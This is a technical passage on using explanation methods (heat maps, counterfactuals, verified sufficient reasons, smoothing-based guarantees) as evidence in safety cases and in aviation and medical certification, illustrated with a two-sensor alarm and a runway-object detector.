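For text, *UNMASK* (2026) first checks each suspicious cue against real examples. It selects texts that contain the cue but don't belong to the class associated with it, and measures how often the model still predicts that class. If the model does so significantly more often than when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to counterfactual testing. Once someone has suggested a cue, an assessor could run the first check with only labelled data and queries to the model.

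### Whether people can predict the model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers on new inputs. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) in which heat maps of an image classifier improved participants' understanding of the model's behaviour but gave them limited help in predicting its outputs. They also cite Nguyen and colleagues (2021), who found that attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

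In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after studying explanations, on text and tabular data. LIME improved their predictions on tabular data, where each feature has a meaning of its own, so the result is more relevant to a loan model than to a camera system.

Faults can be hard to find even in readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) gave people linear models of house prices with visible coefficients, and participants still struggled to spot the models' mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite this work as evidence that supposedly interpretable models can even reduce people's ability to detect and correct errors. People can apparently follow a calculation without noticing that its answer is unreasonable, so an assessor who receives one of Rudin's rule lists still has to test it.

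### Faults found with each family

| Family | Faults that people have found or confirmed | What they also needed | What it has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local surrogates | Snow in wolf photographs, irrelevant words in newsgroup messages | Inputs that contained the cue, and new data to confirm the effect | Many implanted patches |
| Feature attribution | Copyright tags on horses, markers on chest X-rays | Maps of many images, edited images or data from another hospital | Background blur, with false alarms for tags |
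| Counterfactuals | Use of race in a bail model, planted tags on faces | Several counterfactuals, and a generator able to produce the cue | Cues the generator can't produce |
| Concept activation vectors | Planted tags, stripes and captions | The name of the concept, in advance | Background blur, and any concept nobody tests |

These are mostly cues that a person can point to or name. People had little success finding cues spread across an image, such as blur or texture, so an applicant who suspects that a model relies on such a cue would do better to vary it directly in tests.

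## Explanations that carry a guarantee

Researchers call an explanation "certified" or "verified" when someone has proved a mathematical property of it, such as that a heat map would stay the same if the image changed slightly. An aviation authority makes a much larger claim when it certifies a product. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the European rules as requiring avionic systems to perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. It treats formal proof as one source of evidence that a system meets this requirement, alongside robustness, explainability, data management and the development process. A proof about an explanation can therefore be only part of the evidence for certification.

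### Sufficient reasons and their dual

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of an input's features whose values guarantee the model's decision. Every input with the same values for those features gets the same decision, and dropping any feature from the set breaks this guarantee. The critics of SHAP use the same idea to decide which features are relevant.

A contrastive explanation, the dual of a sufficient reason, is a minimal set C of features whose change can alter the decision while all other features keep their values. Every sufficient reason A shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation C. Otherwise, changing the features in C could alter the decision while those in A stayed fixed, which is impossible because fixing A guarantees the decision.

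| Input to the two-sensor alarm | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |
| (0.5, 0.5) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| (0.9, 0.1) | {x₁} | {x₁} |

At (1, 1), either sensor's reading alone keeps the alarm on, so both must change to stop it. At (0.5, 0.5), both readings are needed to keep the alarm on, so a large enough drop in either one stops it.

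For the faulty alarm that ignores x₂, {x₁} is both the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive set at (1, 1). An assessor who received only the sufficient reason {x₁} couldn't tell the two alarms apart, because it is also a sufficient reason for the original alarm. The contrastive set distinguishes them, because changing x₁ alone at (1, 1) stops the faulty alarm but not the original.

### Freeing one feature at a time

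In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed such explanations for neural networks by translating the network into logical constraints for an automated solver. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes these networks as very simple, for example with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units to tell two handwritten digits apart. VeriX handles larger networks. It also limits how far the free features may move, because explanations that allow for every possible value can be too coarse to be useful.

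VeriX keeps two lists, the free features and the explanation, both empty at first:

1. Take the next feature.
2. Ask a verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of a network, whether the decision stays the same when this feature and all the free ones move by up to ε and the rest keep their values.
3. If the verifier proves this, add the feature to the free ones.
4. If the verifier finds an input with a different decision, add the feature to the explanation and store that input as a counterfactual.
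5. Repeat until no features remain.

With ε = 1, the alarm's readings can take any value in their range. Starting from the input (1, 1), the verifier tests x₁ first. It proves that the alarm sounds for every x₁ while x₂ is 1, so x₁ becomes free. When x₂ may change as well, the verifier finds a silent input such as (0, 0), so x₂ goes into the explanation. The result is {x₂}, but testing x₂ first would have given {x₁}. An engineer who tried only one order might wrongly conclude that the alarm uses only one sensor. With ε = 0.5, neither reading can fall below 0.5, so the alarm always sounds and the explanation is empty.

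Wu and colleagues prove that the explanation is sufficient for changes up to ε if the verifier never accepts a false statement. It is also minimal if the verifier never fails to prove a true one. A minimal explanation may not be the smallest, but finding the smallest would mean searching exponentially many candidates. VeriX therefore tries to keep the explanation small by first testing the pixels that affect the network's confidence least. On MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, this order gave explanations averaging 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order.

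The same paper compares VeriX with Anchors, whose rules only have to hold for most sampled inputs. When the researchers combined each anchor with 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations preserved the network's decision with all of them. They report 100% for VeriX, but that figure covers only changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, a far easier condition than a new background.

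They also explained a network that estimates, from a wing camera, how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The explanations included the centreline and a more distant line, but also part of the bottom middle of the picture. The researchers attribute this to the network checking whether the centreline is absent there. They suggest that the estimate would remain acceptable under modest changes, such as brightness varying with the weather. The guarantee doesn't cover a change in the weather, because it holds the explanation's own pixels fixed and the weather would alter those too.

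### A verifier and a counterfactual on either side of the boundary

To answer a query, a verifier computes bounds on the score for a whole region of inputs at once. Suppose each of the alarm's readings may fall by up to ε from (1, 1). Their sum is then at least 2 − 2ε, so

h ≤ max(0, 2ε − 1) and f ≥ 1 − max(0, 2ε − 1).

This lower bound on the score is at least 0.8 when ε is at most 0.6. The verifier has proved that the alarm sounds at every input in that region without running the model on any of them.

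In a deep network the bounds get looser from layer to layer, because the calculation combines worst cases that no single input produces together. If they are too loose to settle the question, the verifier can use branch and bound. It picks a ReLU that might be flat or sloping in the region, treats the two cases separately, and gets tighter bounds for each. With k such units there may be 2ᵏ cases, so practical verifiers stop after a time limit and return "inconclusive".

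A proof that the decision stays the same within some radius of an input gives a lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary, and a counterfactual gives an upper limit. An engineer can narrow the gap between these limits by repeatedly testing the radius halfway between them. For the alarm at (1, 1), the search can start with limits of 0 and 1.414, the straight-line distance to the silent input (0, 0).

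| Radius tested | Verifier's answer | Distance to the boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | Proved | 0.707 and 1.414 |
| 1.061 | Counterfactual found | 0.707 and 1.061 |
| 0.884 | Counterfactual found | 0.707 and 0.884 |
| 0.795 | Proved | 0.795 and 0.884 |
| 0.840 | Proved | 0.840 and 0.884 |
| 0.862 | Counterfactual found | 0.840 and 0.862 |
| 0.851 | Counterfactual found | 0.840 and 0.851 |

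The limits meet at 0.85, the distance to (0.4, 0.4). If the verifier had timed out at 0.795 and at every larger radius below 0.884, the engineer would know only that the distance to the boundary was between 0.707 and 0.884. An assessor should ask for both limits, because the gap between them shows how uncertain that distance is.

As in any counterfactual search, the result depends on the distance measure. Many verifiers cap the largest change to any single feature, and by that measure the limits meet at 0.6. One query confirms the counterfactual, but the proof depends on the verifier being correct.

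A proof that needs less computation uses a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the score can change anywhere. The alarm's score changes by at most √2 per unit of straight-line distance. At (1, 1) it is 0.2 above the threshold, which guarantees an alarm at every point within 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. This guarantee is correct but covers only a sixth of the real distance, because the calculation uses the steepest slope everywhere and the score is flat around (1, 1).

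### The cost for larger networks

VeriX took nearly three minutes per digit and over 14 minutes per traffic sign. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces its successor, VeriX+, which tests batches of pixels together and splits a batch only if the proof fails. For a convolutional network on MNIST, this and other improvements cut the average time from 439 to 42 seconds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses simplified versions of the network, adding detail as needed, and reports taking 36% to 56% less time than the standard one-at-a-time method.

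When a time limit leaves the verifier inconclusive about a pixel, the standard method puts that pixel in the explanation without distinguishing it from pixels whose change does alter the decision. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) instead sorts pixels into invariant, counterfactual and unknown groups. Its method, FaVeX, also lets the unknown pixels vary in later queries. This enlarges the region the verifier examines, so counterfactuals are easier to find.

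With one minute per query, the standard method found no counterfactuals for either of the two convolutional networks tested, one with about 25,000 ReLUs and the other with about 230,000.

| Network and images | Largest change to a pixel | Standard method, minutes per image | FaVeX with three groups, minutes per image | Features in the FaVeX explanation | Of these, with a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
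| 25,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.25 | 45 | 10 | 255 | 160 |
| 25,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 150 | 19 | 462 | 210 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.25 | 239 | 74 | 457 | 207 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 425 | 109 | 733 | 467 |

These are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. The researchers had trained both networks to be robust, which tends to make proofs easier, so an ordinary network of the same size might take longer. The images are also thumbnails, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels could need up to 50,176 queries, or about five weeks at one minute each.

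Large explanations are also hard for people to use. For the larger network, the explanation of an MNIST digit includes 58% of the pixels. The 207 pixels with counterfactuals are more informative, and in one example they showed a recognisable change of digit.

Robust training also makes explanations smaller. When Wu, Li and colleagues trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples, its average explanation for a correct answer shrank from 177 to 128 pixels, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. This fits an informal conjecture by Günther and colleagues that a model with useful local explanations at every input must already be simple.

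Explanation size can serve as a warning. In the normally trained network, explanations of wrong answers averaged 399 pixels. For another MNIST network, size separated digits from unrelated photographs with an AUC of 0.93 or 0.98, depending on the photographs. An investigator could use explanation size after an incident, but computing it takes tens of seconds per image, which is too slow for monitoring in flight.

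### Heat maps with a statistical guarantee

Tiny changes to an image can rearrange its heat map without changing the network's answer. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee against this for any attribution method:

1. Mark each pixel 1 if its attribution is in the top K%, and 0 otherwise.
2. Add random noise to the image and repeat, 100 times in their experiments.
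3. Label a pixel "important" if it gets a 1 with probability above a threshold τ, and "unimportant" if it gets a 0 with probability above τ. Otherwise, give it no label.

With noise of standard deviation σ, the labels hold for every image within a straight-line distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Anani and colleagues mostly used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which gives R = 0.10. Because they estimate the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It covers the smoothed labels, not the original heat map.

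A radius of 0.10 is very small for an image. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and all change equally, each can move by only 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. The guarantee covers faint noise or a slight change to a few pixels, but not the changes caused by dusk or rain.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers. At the input layer, RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, had the largest share of pixels with guaranteed labels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network by fixed rules, came second. Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients had almost none.

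At the final layer, gradients and guided backpropagation scored very well for robustness on ResNet-18 because they produced nearly the same grid-like pattern whatever the noise. In a test with four photographs of different classes arranged in a square, these maps located the right one no better than chance. A map that always highlighted the centre of the image would get a perfect robustness score too, so an applicant who reports guaranteed pixels should also show that the map depends on the network.

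### Attributions that survive extra features

Another kind of guarantee concerns the features an attribution ranks highest. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LIME selects parts of a photograph that are enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead turtle when everything else is masked. Unmasking three more parts changes the prediction to "coral reef". An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if adding up to r features never changes the decision. The stability rate is the share of such additions that leave the decision unchanged.

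The stability rate can distinguish between two faulty versions of the two-sensor alarm. In one version, a hidden defect drops the score to 0 when x₂ is more than 0.5 below x₁. If an explanation of (1, 1) selects only x₁ and masking sets x₂ to 0, this alarm is silent at the masked input (1, 0). It stays silent if no feature is added to the explanation but sounds if x₂ is added, so the stability rate at radius 1 is 0.5. The same explanation has a rate of 1 for the other version, which ignores x₂.

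For larger models, Jin and colleagues estimate the rate from N random additions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

185 samples are enough to keep the error within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. If the aim is hard stability and every sample agrees, ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) samples are enough to limit exceptions to a share ε with confidence 1 − δ. Limiting exceptions to 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 samples, as it does for an anchor. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but that overstates the result, because hard stability allows no exceptions.

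The guarantee applies to one input, to additions drawn uniformly at random, and to partly masked images that the network may never process in service. One advantage is that it requires only queries to the original model.

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) describes an earlier method that changes the model instead. It averages the classifier's outputs over inputs with randomly dropped features, which limits how much any few features can affect the result. The paper reports strong guarantees with a small loss of accuracy, but Jin and colleagues find the guarantees conservative and the loss significant. The proof covers the averaged model, so it does not directly apply to the product being certified unless the applicant installs that model and accepts the extra computing time for every decision.

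### Counterfactuals that survive a change of weights

A counterfactual can fail when engineers update the model. To guarantee that it won't, they have to define which new models the guarantee covers, such as all those whose weights differ from the old model's by at most δ, and then prove that the counterfactual's decision holds for the worst of them.

Three numbers feed the alarm's hidden unit: the constant 1 and a weight of 1 on each reading. If each may change by up to δ, a silent input is most at risk when the constant falls and both weights rise. The alarm stays silent at a total reading s if

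(1 − δ) − (1 + δ)s > 0.2.

The counterfactual (0.39, 0.39) meets this condition for δ up to 0.011, and (0.35, 0.35) meets it up to 0.058. The second is only slightly farther from (1, 1) but tolerates about five times as much change. The proof covers every combination of weights within the limit, so the guarantee is not probabilistic.

This kind of guarantee suits the conversion of a model to aircraft hardware, because the engineer knows the largest rounding error in advance. Storing weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits changes each weight by at most about 0.004, so both counterfactuals remain valid if the conversion changes nothing else.

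Retraining has no such built-in limit. Two training runs of a deep network can produce models that behave similarly but have very different weights. A guarantee based on small changes would then no longer apply, even if the counterfactual still worked. The engineer could instead retrain the model many times and test the counterfactual on each version. If it works in all 59 of 59 independent runs, the formula that Jin and colleagues use gives 95% confidence that it would work for at least 95% of models trained that way. This result covers repeated training on the same kind of data, but would not extend to a model trained next year on new data.

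### True of the model, wrong for the task

A bad model can satisfy any of these guarantees. The faulty alarm is silent at (0, 1), and a verifier could correctly prove that {x₁} is a sufficient reason, because no value of x₂ can trigger the alarm while x₁ is 0. This silence is dangerous, but an assessor can recognise the fault only by comparing the proof with the requirement that the alarm shall sound when the readings add up to 0.8 or more.

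With a requirement that precise, the engineer doesn't need an explanation, because the verifier can search directly for an input that leaves the alarm silent even though its readings add up to at least 0.8. It would find (0, 1) for the faulty alarm and prove that the original has no such input anywhere in the square of possible readings.

Perception systems rarely have such a requirement. Vidot and colleagues point out that nobody can write down every way a runway might look in different weather and light, so engineers use millions of images instead. A verifier can then usually prove only a substitute property, such as that the answer doesn't change when an image changes slightly. Vidot and colleagues consider this robustness only a partial demonstration of the intended function.

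The substitute also depends on the answer being right. VeriX explains a network's classification whether or not it is correct, so if a detector misses a pedestrian, the proof may show only that the detector would still miss that pedestrian under every small change to the image. For the classifier that mistook huskies for wolves, a sufficient reason made up entirely of snow would likewise be accurate. The proof would establish that the snow was enough for the answer "wolf", but a person would still have to know that snow is the wrong reason.

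## How explanations serve as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains a claim, the reasons certain evidence would support that claim, the evidence itself and the doubt that remains. A heat map can serve as evidence only if the argument includes a description of what the map would look like if the claim were false.

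### A runway-object detector

Suppose a camera on an approaching aircraft photographs the runway, and a network scores each photograph for the presence of a vehicle, an animal or debris. A score of 0.5 or more alerts the crew. For the training photographs, airport staff mostly parked the vehicles near the start of the runway, which is marked with a row of white stripes. The applicant claims that the network does not rely on these stripes.

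"Rely" is too vague to test, so the engineers claim instead that changing only the stripes changes the alert in fewer than 1% of photographs taken within the declared operating conditions. They argue that a detector that used the stripes would respond if the stripes disappeared and everything else stayed the same.

Data checks show how much the training rewarded the wrong rule. Suppose the 10,000 training photographs divide as follows:

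| | Stripes visible | No stripes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Object on the runway | 3,600 | 400 |
| Runway clear | 1,200 | 4,800 |

A detector that looked only for stripes would be right on 8,400 of them, or 84%. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a group that included Airbus, Renault and Thales, warns that nobody can guarantee in advance that a sample of images is representative. It adds that engineers can still detect some samples that aren't. This table shows one such sample. The applicant could collect more photographs for the two smaller cells and retrain.

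The test results need the same breakdown. If the detector misses 20 of 1,000 objects, its overall miss rate is 2%. But if 900 of the objects were near stripes and 100 were not, it could have missed 9 of the 900 (1%) and 11 of the 100 (11%). *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) likewise proposes a local performance requirement alongside a global one for a helicopter's runway alignment system.

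Unequal miss rates could have another cause, such as distance from the camera, so the engineers need pairs of photographs that differ only in the stripes. Some pairs should contain objects and others should not. The engineers should compare the scores as well as the alerts. If removing the stripes lowers a truck's score from 0.95 to 0.55, the crew still gets an alert on a clear day but might not get one in haze. Editing software can leave traces that affect the network, so some pairs should be unedited, such as photographs of the same truck before and after repainting.

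Explanations can add to this evidence:

| Explanation | What it adds | Result that would count against the claim | Doubt that remains if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps of photographs that caused alerts | Cues nobody thought to test, such as tyre marks or runway lights | Strong highlights on the stripes, if removing the stripes then changes the alert | Maps can miss a cue the network uses |
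| Counterfactual search that may alter only the stripes | The smallest change to the stripes that reverses an alert | Any realistic change of this kind | The search may have overlooked one |
| TCAV for "stripes", at several layers | A result for the whole class of photographs with objects | Scores consistently above or below those of random CAVs | The CAV may represent something that accompanies stripes, and the score ignores the size of the effect |

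The counterfactual search must be restricted because an ordinary search might erase the truck and leave the stripes unchanged. TCAV suits this claim unusually well because the claim already specifies the concept to test.

How much a clean result should reassure an assessor depends on how often the method would have found the fault. Suppose the assessor starts with a 20% suspicion that the detector relies on the stripes, and that heat maps would look clean for 90% of sound detectors and 60% of faulty ones. By Bayes' rule, clean maps reduce the suspicion to

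(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%.

Suppose also that the paired photographs would raise no concern for 95% of sound detectors and 2% of faulty ones. If we start again from a 20% probability that the detector is faulty, finding no concern in the photographs lowers that probability to about 0.5%.

These rates are invented, and a real applicant would have to estimate them. One way is to train several detectors to rely on the stripes, as researchers did with hospital tags on X-rays, and count how many each explanation method exposes. Delseny and colleagues observe that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct are still lacking. Planting a fault doesn't show that an explanation is correct, but it gives the assessor a detection rate for that fault.

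Some doubt will remain about airports with unfamiliar markings and about background cues nobody has tested. The safety case should state this doubt and explain how the rest of the aircraft compensates for it. Delseny and colleagues suggest monitoring, redundancy and recovery mechanisms at system level. Here, that could mean a second source of runway information, such as ground radar.

### Interviews with fifteen experts

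For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people between January and March 2024, all with knowledge of both certification and AI or explanation methods. The researchers found them through their own networks, and all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The interviews are therefore a good source of arguments, but they can't reliably show how common each view is.

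Some people expected explanations to have little influence on certification, either because other measures exist, such as minimum performance scores, or because explanation methods can't be robust or comprehensive enough for complex applications. Others, especially people who had used explanations successfully, wanted them included because they reveal problems early in development. Even these supporters often described explanations as a small piece of the evidence, alongside testing and formal verification, and considered human inspectors essential.

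Interviewees had succeeded mostly in debugging, using explanations to find errors in existing systems, check whether a model under development was plausible, and understand their data better. Other projects failed because the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations, experts had no time for them, or nobody knew enough to verify a correlation the method had found. SHAP was a common choice because it is free and easy to use, although the interviewees knew the criticisms of it. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a popular method suits the claim.

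Almost all the interviewees doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability, or thought that measuring it would at least require user studies. This poses a problem for standards. Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, recommends analysing interpretability to show that decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts, and that such an analysis can become a pass/fail criterion. The runway example suggests a partial solution. If the requirement limits how often the stripes may change an alert, nobody needs to measure how explainable the detector is.

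Two interviewees raised a more serious worry. Certifiers have so far checked whether evidence conforms to the relevant standards and assumed that it is correct. With explanations, that assumption can fail even if everyone is honest. A supplier could follow a standard requiring heat maps, document every setting and still submit maps that are wrong about the stripes. Fresz and colleagues ask who would then be responsible. They consider it hardly possible, with current methods, for manufacturers to guarantee that the evidence is correct. Certifiers could instead examine how the manufacturer produced it, but that requires deep knowledge of AI and of explanation methods.

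Another interviewee pointed out that conventional testing relies on two assumptions that trained models violate. Testers assume that one test result holds for all similar inputs, so if a system detects a truck at 300 metres, they expect it to detect one at 310. They also assume that a competent programmer's mistakes won't look random. The interviewee recommended writing such assumptions down, and the argument in a safety case is the natural place for them.

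### The supplier's interest and the assessor's access

A supplier can manipulate a model's explanations. Even an honest supplier has an incentive to stop looking once the heat maps appear sensible, because each further analysis costs money and might delay approval. An assessor can reduce this problem by agreeing with the supplier beforehand on the methods, settings and photographs, and on which results would count against the claim. The supplier should then report every run.

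An agreement of this kind is hard to enforce if the assessor sees only the supplier's report. For the runway detector, each further kind of access allows further checks:

| What the assessor has | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| The supplier's report | Whether the evidence has the required form |
| Queries to the detector | Counterfactuals, and pairs of photographs that the assessor chooses |
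| The weights of the version that will fly | Heat maps and TCAV scores, by recomputing them |
| The training data and development records | The number of photographs with stripes and objects, and how many versions the supplier tried |

For this claim, the assessor can repeat the most informative test, the paired photographs, using only queries. Suppliers who would never hand over their weights might agree to allow queries. If the assessor needs the weights, an independent laboratory could run the analysis under a confidentiality agreement, or the assessor could work on the supplier's premises. In either case, the assessor should confirm that the model under analysis is the one that will go into service.

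### The case for certification through explanation

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, give explanations a much larger role, as "a pathway to formal certification and auditing". They compare explanation to structural inspection, which shows why a structure behaves as it does, not only how well it did in past tests. Their best argument concerns rare events, such as mechanical failures, for which test data are scarce. A model that has learned the right mechanism is more likely to perform well in such events than one that has learned a coincidence, but the two may be similarly accurate on ordinary cases.

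Their framework has three parts:

- Engineers compare explanations with known physics, such as conservation laws.
- They put the model under unusual conditions and watch whether its explanations stay stable, which may reveal a failure before accuracy drops.
- They treat inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain.

Comparing attributions with known physics is promising for a model that predicts airflow, because engineers know a good deal about what should influence its predictions. They have no comparable law for determining which pixels should reveal a truck on a runway. Inconsistent attributions can also come from the explanation method's settings, so engineers would have to rule out that cause before concluding that the model is at fault.

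Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation. They also accept that an explanation regulators can't interpret provides no basis for accountability. Their article is a Perspective, which argues for a position, and it reports no certification trial.

In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) makes the more modest proposal of adding explanations to safety documents that the National Health Service (NHS) in England already requires. Two NHS standards govern the safety of health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which records each known hazard with its controls and evidence. Gigiu, an independent researcher, would add explanations at five points. Global explanations would help identify hazards for the log, and explanations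 of single cases would support validation. Clinicians would then review whether they could use the explanations. The safety case would summarise the findings, and monitoring after release would check for changes in the explanations over time.

Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. SHAP values averaged over many patients showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The hazard log therefore gained an entry for patients with unusual symptoms, whom the model might miss. After the developers added data and retrained the model, SHAP showed a better balance, and LIME explanations of individual predictions agreed with medical expectations.

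The hazard entry is a good use of SHAP because it treats an odd explanation as a possible risk to patients. The improved balance is weaker evidence that the hazard has gone, because retraining can produce attributions that doctors find sensible without reducing the number of missed patients. Someone should also test the new model on patients with unusual symptoms. Similarly, a heat map showing that the runway detector relied on the stripes could justify adding an entry to the hazard log, but closing that entry would require evidence from the paired photographs.

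Gigiu treats explanations as supporting rather than conclusive evidence and recommends reporting how stable they are. The paper also recommends linking each explanation to the exact version of the model and data that produced it, which would help an assessor reproduce it. The framework is not NHS policy and, as Gigiu says, nobody has yet tested it in a live NHS setting. Gigiu suggests starting with lower-risk software, such as clinical documentation tools.

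### What regulators have accepted

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a neural network for which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed on a means of compliance. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed the network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company's submission to the FAA covered the network's design and intended use, the training data and process, and test results. The paper lists no explanation method among this evidence.

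The agreement settles how Collins may demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't certify a product. It is a limited precedent for a runway detector because Collins and the FAA chose a function of low criticality, in which the network only advises and the pilot decides.

The FAA has told industry that it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence for six characteristics of a trained model: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and completeness of the data. Explainability isn't on the list, but sensitivity is the change in the output when an input changes, which a gradient measures for small changes. An applicant could therefore submit some of the calculations used in explanations as evidence of sensitivity, without calling them explanations.

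EASA asks for explainability, and Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps as one technique an applicant might use. Where full insight into a model isn't possible, EASA expects additional safety measures. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine-learning systems by the end of 2025, but they describe no approved product whose file used a post-hoc explanation. In June 2026, the US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. It pointed to new standards and run-time assurance, which monitors a system while it operates, as ways to address this.

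The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a trial programme in which developers and the regulator examine how existing rules work for AI medical devices. The Datasphere Initiative's case study of the programme, *MHRA* (2026), reports that one developer, OncoFlow, refined its explainability tools there in simulated clinical settings. OncoFlow's software analyses clinical notes and guidelines to support decisions about cancer treatment.

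After the interviews by Fresz and colleagues, the regulator also held a workshop on explainability with people from industry, clinical practice and research. The resulting report, MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, is not formal policy, so manufacturers can't rely on it as a rule. Taking part in the Airlock also doesn't count as approval. Manufacturers generally keep their full technical files confidential, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether an approved medical device's file contained an explanation, or whether the explanation affected the approval decision.
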